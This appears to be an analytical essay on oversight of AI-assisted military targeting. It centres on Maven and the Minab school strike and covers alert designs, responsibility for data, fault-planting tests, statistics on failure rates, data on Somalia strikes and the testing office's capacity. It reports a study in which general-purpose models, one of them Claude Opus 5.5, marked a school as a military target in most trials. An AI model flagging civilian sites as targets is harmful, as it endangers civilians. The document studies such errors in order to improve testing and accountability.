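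When staff can't examine every alert, a less sensitive checker can protect more people if it raises fewer false alarms. If staff examine a random half of the 114 alerts, they will find about 8 of the 20 errors. Another checker might catch only 60% of wrong files but flag just 1% of sound ones. Staff would then have about 22 alerts to examine, and by examining them all they would find 12 errors. The first checker does better only if staff examine more than three quarters of its alerts.

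The order in which staff check target records also matters. Before the war with Iran, they updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed locations for later, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense for protecting US forces, but it leaves the buildings most likely to have acquired civilian users until last.

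### Warnings, written reasons and hard blocks

An alert on a target file can work in three ways. The user can dismiss a simple warning with a click. A stricter alert requires the user to type a reason before continuing. A hard block stops the file until someone supplies new evidence, and no one can override the block by signing off.

The table applies each design to the same 1,000 files. It assumes that staff follow up half of the alerts if they can dismiss them, three quarters if they must write a reason to skip one, and all of them under a hard block. The first two shares are illustrative guesses. The table also assumes that every follow-up resolves the issue.

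| Design | Wrong files stopped | Wrong files that proceed | Sound files delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 12 | 49 |
| Written reason | 12 | 8 | 74 |
| Hard block | 16 | 4 | 98 |

The argument for a warning rather than a block is that software can't know the officer's circumstances. The officer may have intelligence that isn't in the file yet, or may face a launcher that is about to fire. Warnings also cause little disruption, so designers can use them for signals too weak to justify a block. But they are easiest to ignore when time is short, which is when errors are most likely. According to Aydogan, the alerts that commanders reportedly set aside before the Minab strike were warnings of this kind, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform to prompt users to re-verify old information.

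Requiring a written reason makes the user stop and leaves a record with a name on it. Evidence from medicine suggests this can change behaviour. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested several prompts on doctors who were about to prescribe antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help. A prompt that suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect. When a prompt asked for a written justification that would appear in the patient's record, such prescriptions fell by about 7 percentage points more than in the control group.

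People under pressure can end up pasting "operational necessity" as the reason for alert after alert, because writing honest reasons for all 114 would take nine and a half hours at five minutes each. The form could instead ask for a specific observation, such as "image of 3 February shows missile canisters in the yard", and the software could reject any reason that doesn't link to one.

Hard blocks protect best in theory but cause the most delay. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing two drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding when combined. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under standard practice. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had received necessary treatment too late. The trial did not involve soldiers, and its percentages won't carry over to a command centre, but the trade-off between protection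 and delay probably will.

The harm from delay depends on the target. Even a barracks loses value as a target if its soldiers leave after the first bombs fall elsewhere. In the example, a hard block delays about six correct files for every wrong one it stops, so it is justified if preventing one wrong strike matters more than avoiding six delays. That decision is easy for fixed buildings that may be full of children. It is much harder for an incoming threat, and commanders would soon abandon a rule that blocked self-defence. Planners could avoid most of the delay by running the check a week before a planned attack. Forty reviewers could clear all the alerts in about half a day, so the command could keep its launch date and the advantage of surprise.

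A mixture of hard blocks and milder responses is probably sensible. Hard blocks would apply only to planned targets, and only for a few serious problems, such as a no-strike entry at the aim point, two independent sources that show a school, or no observation date for the site's function. Weaker contradictions would require a written reason, and trivial ones would appear as a note. Staff under pressure have a motive to get round any hard block, for example by moving a fixed site to the list of urgent targets, so somebody outside the strike team should watch for sudden reclassifications.

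### Who answers for data quality

Several organisations handle the data behind a target, and each can believe that another is checking it. Palantir says it isn't responsible for spotting bad data, while some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to spot it. The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the flaws in its databases, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts and didn't directly address the problems.

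Sharing responsibility for checking records is dangerous because each organisation may leave the work to the others. Suppose an organisation would check 80% of records if it alone were responsible, but only 20% if it expected others to check them too. Three organisations each checking 20% independently would leave 51% of records unchecked, compared with 20% if one organisation were solely responsible.

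The law is fairly clear that the attacking force is responsible for the decision to strike. It must verify the target, and a disclaimer in a software contract doesn't transfer that duty. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, draws the same conclusion from military practice, saying there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The command that must verify a record often has no right to change it, and the agency that can change it doesn't decide on the strike. If a command refuses to use a doubtful record, another command can still use it. The agency therefore needs a duty of its own, such as a deadline for answering each challenge to an entry, and funding for the analysts who would do this.

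The supplier's share of responsibility is more contested. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) argues that failing to set up such a platform properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. This puts the blame on the user rather than on Palantir, the supplier, but it holds only if Maven offered the right settings and somebody had told the staff about them. Marta Bo, a researcher at the institute, made the argument conditionally in March 2026, before much of the later reporting.

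A contract could remove some of this uncertainty without making a software company liable for a war. It could require the supplier to list every check the software performs, and every check users might expect that it doesn't, and to show on the screen whether each one ran. It could also require the supplier's engineers to report any bad data they find. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir has former senior officers working inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, and they may well find some. The government would still have to name an officer who accepts or rejects the data before each campaign.

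Bo recommends keeping better logs of decisions for later review, possibly with blockchain technology, which makes changes to a log easy to detect. Blockchain can't correct a false date entered at the start, and an ordinary log with a copy held by an outside inspector might work nearly as well. The US strikes in Iraq in February 2024 show why some record is needed. A senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

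Brian Hudson proposes a stronger remedy in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus. Hudson's rule would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. It would have applied from the first day of the war with Iran, before most of the 13,500 US strikes that Hudson cites, almost all of which Maven supported.

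An enemy would gain from any pause in strikes, and could try to cause one by placing civilians near its forces or inventing casualties. A narrower rule would suspend only strikes on targets that share the suspected fault, such as fixed sites whose function nobody had confirmed for five years, and would still allow defensive strikes. A pause that required an official admission would not have begun after the Minab strike, because the United States has still not formally accepted responsibility. If credible evidence were enough, the preliminary internal finding of early March would have started the pause within about two weeks of the attack.

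## Testing systems and counting their errors

Anyone deciding whether a system needs a warning, a block or a pause has to know how often it recommends a wrong strike. Measuring the detector's accuracy or testing any other single part doesn't establish that rate.

### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Suppose registration software must place objects to within 50 m, and it passes its test with a largest error of 40 m. Developers test the association software separately, on perfectly aligned data with a position error of 10 m, and it also passes. At that position error, the software can capture 99% of a truck's true reports by accepting those within 30 m of its expected position. When the two programs run together, a 40 m registration error puts most of the truck's reports outside that radius, and the software may attach another vehicle's report to the truck's track. The separate tests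 missed this failure because the association test used perfectly aligned data, while the registration requirement allows errors of up to 50 m.

Multiplying the parts' success rates gives a reliable figure for the whole system only if their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result. Under those assumptions, five steps that are each right 99% of the time would produce a correct result about 95% of the time. But a later step may correct an earlier error or make it worse. The system also includes its staff. Some officers at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and testing the software alone would not have revealed that expectation.

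One part of a targeting system can work correctly in a strike that goes wrong. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies it as the vehicle carrying a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press, about 300 m from the raid. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

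If Barakat's account is right, a test of the detector would still have scored this as a success, because the software correctly found a vehicle. The error was treating the people inside as a threat. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so earlier readers of the case had no reason to ask about it.

### Planting faults

An end-to-end test runs the whole process on target files whose correct answer the testers already know. The testers plant a fault in some of the files, send all of them through the software and the usual reviewers at the usual pace, and count how many faulty files become strike recommendations and how many the reviewers approve. The table gives invented results for 100 files with each type of fault. In every one of these files, the fault should lead the system to withhold a recommendation.

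| Planted fault | How testers plant it | Recommended | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | Restore a school's entry from when it was a barracks, with a recent edit date | 90 | 60 |
| Shifted coordinate | Move the aim point 300 m, onto another building | 40 | 10 |
| Duplicated report | Enter one report twice under different names | 70 | 50 |
| Lost sensor | Cut a feed without announcing it | 50 | 20 |

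In this example the software stopped only 10 of the outdated records and reviewers stopped another 30, so a better check on dates would help more than a better check on coordinates. Testers can also estimate the overall error rate:

wrong approvals = Σ (share of real files with the fault) × (share of planted faults approved)

Suppose an audit of randomly chosen files finds that 12 in 1,000 rest on outdated records and 8 in 1,000 have shifted coordinates. If tests show that 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second are wrongly approved, the expected number of wrong approvals is 12 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1, or 8 in 1,000. This figure is rough, because a rate of 60% measured in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

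Test results depend heavily on which faults the tester chooses. In the driving systems that Gao and colleagues tested, rotating the laser scanner by half a degree about either of two axes left the three car detectors with at least 92% of their normal performance. The same rotation about the third axis cut their performance to between 41% and 45% of normal. A tester who tried only one of the first two axes would have called the systems robust. The researchers also checked that their simulated weather was realistic. Classifiers trained to recognise real fog and rain labelled about 98% of the simulated scenes correctly.

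Reviewers may miss fewer faults when faults are common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If half the files in a targeting test are faulty, reviewers will probably seem far more sceptical than they would be in war. Planting faults in 2% of files is more realistic, but testers then need 5,000 files to try 100 faults. They can run the software on that many overnight, but human reviewers might need months of exercises to get through them. The tests need an isolated copy of the system, so that a planted target can never reach a missile crew.

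Vals AI, an outside research firm, has tried a small part of such a test. It gave 14 current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, including one that showed children on a playground, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of ordinary trials, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, though results differed widely between manufacturers. Asking for military targets may have encouraged the error, and the trial used general-purpose models, not Maven. Even so, the results suggest that a recent picture may not be enough to correct an old label.

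Planted faults measure only the failures that testers have thought of. To find the rest, they need a large number of ordinary files.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the true rate of wrong recommendations is p. The chance that n independent trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to make that chance 5% or less:

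n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives the approximate number of trials needed with no failures, which is 300 for a rate of 1 in 100 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A system that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, which would mean about 390 wrong recommendations in 13,000.

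The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 files come in batches of 20, and the files in each batch share an analyst and a set of images. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the files are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1,030 independent trials. A test with no errors would then support an error rate below about 1 in 345. Changes to the software weaken the result further, since a new language model or ranking formula may fail where the old one did not. Maven went through dozens of changes after the Minab strike alone.

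### Why strikes in war are poor trials

About 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days during the Iran war, but a strike counts as a trial only if its outcome is known, and strikes often destroy the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there killed 91 to 167 civilians in 37 incidents, while US forces have confirmed five deaths in five incidents. If official inquiries recognise only 5 of every 37 harmful strikes, then 3,000 strikes without a recorded failure would support a failure rate below about 1 in 135, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

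Civilian deaths are an imperfect measure of wrong targets. Civilians may die in a strike on a correctly identified launcher, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never appear in any count. Many strikes also come from the same lists and databases, so they are not independent.

### Strikes in Somalia after Maven's arrival

Shabibi's study, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in the country. Shabibi writes that, according to Manson's book, Maven arrived at Baledogle air base in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

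| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, though the minimum number of civilians killed per strike also rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

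The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the true share had stayed the same, a difference this large would appear about one time in four.

US policy changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed (The Intercept, 2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that approval of strikes moved from the White House down the chain of command. Private contractors also took on a larger role. These changes could explain both more strikes and more harm per strike. They took effect about nine months before the study's dividing line, so the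 "before" period includes some strikes under the new rules.

The software may help a military find more targets, but later strike numbers also suggest that the president's policy had far more influence on how many it attacked. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second. Strikes fell by three quarters under Biden even though Project Maven kept growing.

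Attributing strikes adds some uncertainty. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* praises Airwars' data but warns that on a crowded battlefield, broad criteria risk crediting other countries' strikes to the United States.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they can't show that Maven increased the harm or rule out a modest improvement, which the policy changes could have hidden. The finding is still a problem for Maven's advocates, because its first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, so the detectors should have had an advantage there.

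### Scoring a fused picture against the truth

A simulation avoids many of these problems because it records where everything actually was. Between 2004 and 2006, the US defence research agency DARPA used this approach in Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a program that estimated the positions and intentions of hidden enemy fighters. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes the experiments, which Kott and Milks helped run. RAID is much older than Maven's detectors and is useful here mainly for its test design.

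They define a fusion system's error as the distance between the true situation S and its estimate S′. One possible test is whether this distance is usually below some limit. But a clever enemy or a poor sensor will make any fusion system look bad, so they preferred to compare RAID with the estimate S″ of a human staff that had received the same information:

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

The left side is the probability that the software is closer to the truth than the staff, and θ is the lowest acceptable value.

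Each experiment consisted of 20 to 30 simulated battles in a city area of 2 km by 2 km. A US-style force of 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles faced 20 teams of insurgents. Retired officers commanded the insurgents and could hide, lay ambushes and deceive as they liked. The commander of the US-style force had a staff of four in half the battles and worked with RAID instead in the rest. The insurgents' commanders didn't know which he was using, and said afterwards that they could not tell. At the start of each battle, the US-style force's commander learned the positions of only about a fifth of the insurgents.

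To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around every estimated position and enlarged all the circles until they contained half of the real positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 50 m or less for 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the human staffs' estimates. Sixty percent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 m or less, and 60% of the staffs' had a radius of 115 m or less.

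RAID clearly did better than the staffs on this measure, but that doesn't make its estimates good enough for a strike. A circle with a radius of 76 m covers 1.8 hectares, or about 45 buildings at the city density used earlier. The measure also leaves out the half of the enemy that was hardest to find, as Kott and Milks acknowledge. It does not penalise false positions, the most dangerous error for civilians, because an extra circle in the wrong place can never make the score worse. The staffs were also in a comfortable conference room, and they had to enter their estimates by hand while RAID's went into the log automatically.

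Testers could use the same design for Maven but score it differently. Two groups of trained staff, one with Maven and one without, would receive the same simulated region, and testers would count the schools, clinics and empty buildings that each group recommended striking. Kott and Milks would have preferred to use real battles, but they found very few in which anyone knew the enemy's true positions well enough.

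### The claim that AI makes targeting more accurate

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". It could plausibly help, because software doesn't get tired, and detecting a person as quickly as the shepherd was detected in the old drone footage could stop a strike and save a life.

RAID is the best controlled evidence for the claim in the public record examined here, because it tested both software and people against a known truth. But it measured how well each found armed enemies, not how often each mistook a civilian for one. Officials more often cite speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said that a team of 20 people with Maven had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*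 (2026). That would be a hundredfold gain per person, but the error rate could be lower, equal or higher.

When a staff produces more targets, its error rate must fall just to keep the number of mistakes constant. If it goes from 100 targets a day to 340 and its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, its wrong targets still rise from 2 a day to 3.4. Advocates can therefore be right that a system has lowered the error rate, while critics are right that it produces more errors per day.

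### What official testers have published

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether weapons and military software work under realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on Maven among the Pentagon-wide or Army programs, where one would most likely appear. It has chapters on related systems, including the military's Global Command and Control System and CEC, the radar-sharing network involved in the Gettysburg accident. The report covers the year before Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System to become a program of record, which may explain the omission. The Pentagon or Palantir may have tested Maven privately, but outsiders would not learn its error rate from a private test.

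The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, acknowledges that live testing in every combat scenario is "simply not feasible" and wants to use more simulation, checked against physical tests. It also wants developers to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early. DOT&E describes gaps in the ability of test ranges to test long-range attacks that depend on a network.

The Pentagon's testing office now has far fewer people for this work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his memo, in which he called some of the office's functions redundant and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. The office was back up to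 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Even so, the office had almost four programs for every position, compared with about two before.

GAO found in a June 2026 report that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee those 173 programs. The office's staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, often outside their own fields. The office also lost senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with the leaders of weapon programs, according to GAO, as quoted in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). GAO warned of a higher risk that faulty systems would reach troops, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

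By August 2026, the office had also removed its reports from public view. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for details such as which planted fault most often gets through, but it is a weak reason to withhold whether anyone tested a system at all.

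### Directive 3000.09 and the law

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, including operational testing, but it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, cue and rank targets, but an operator must select them.

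That second definition seems to describe Maven, but Maven on its own is not a weapon. A lawyer could argue that it becomes part of a weapon system when it passes targets to a launcher. The Pentagon describes it as a tool that helps people decide, and the directive doesn't clearly apply to such a tool. Even if it did, semi-autonomous systems are generally exempt from the review by senior officials that new autonomous weapons must pass. Software that only recommends targets can therefore shape thousands of strikes without going through this review, the strictest in the directive.

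Congress has kept to the same boundary. The defence authorization law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, so an amendment need not be public at first. The 2025 law requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law is broader and calls for a Pentagon team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That framework could cover a model inside Maven, but it would not by itself test the whole process from data record to strike.

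An international treaty might leave the same gap. In November 2026, states at a UN weapons conference were deciding whether to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the UN's definition covers only single systems that both select and strike a target, which would exclude Maven.

### Logs, incident reports and outside review

The US military can't always determine afterward whether AI played a part in a strike. In February 2024, one of its strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. A spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes an official had said were supported by AI.

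A useful log would store the software version, every record behind the recommendation with its observation date, the warnings shown, and the time each reviewer spent on the file. Investigators could then rerun the case with one fact corrected. If changing "barracks" to "school" removes the recommendation, the old record was decisive. If the recommendation remains, something else was also at fault. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so investigators would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each leads to a strike recommendation.

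Existing inquiries rarely examine the technology used in choosing targets. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that did. Staff could easily record on the assessment form which software handled the target file, which model version it used, and whether it displayed a warning. The NGA already has a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, and staff could copy that label into the target file.

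The Pentagon could include the results in the annual report on civilian harm that Congress already requires. In the latest edition, the United States acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If the report also recorded the software's role in each strike, outsiders could compare strikes with and without it. They would have to allow for the possibility that commanders use AI mostly on harder or easier targets.

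Public incident databases can't replace official records. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* relies on two press articles for its entry on the Minab strike. Its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, although the official inquiry has not yet publicly settled whether it was. Such a database can collect cases and preserve links to reports, but it doesn't count strikes that went right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

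Near misses would provide much more data. If reviewers stop 16 of 20 wrong files, there are four times as many near misses as wrong approvals, and the near misses kill no one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a model for collecting them. NASA runs it so that pilots can report mistakes confidentially to someone other than the regulator. A reporting system for targeting would need similar protection, because an analyst who expects to be punished for a wrong label has a reason to correct it without reporting it.

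Near misses can also help estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose two teams check the same files independently. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, including 8 that the first team also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains undetected. But if both teams rely on the same outdated database, the estimate will be too low.

Someone outside the command and the supplier should do these counts, since both have an interest in a low number. DOT&E has the legal role but would need staff who understand databases and language models as well as weapons. Secrecy need not prevent the office from publishing the number of trials, the number of wrong recommendations and the software version. It could give the details of each weakness only to reviewers with security clearance.
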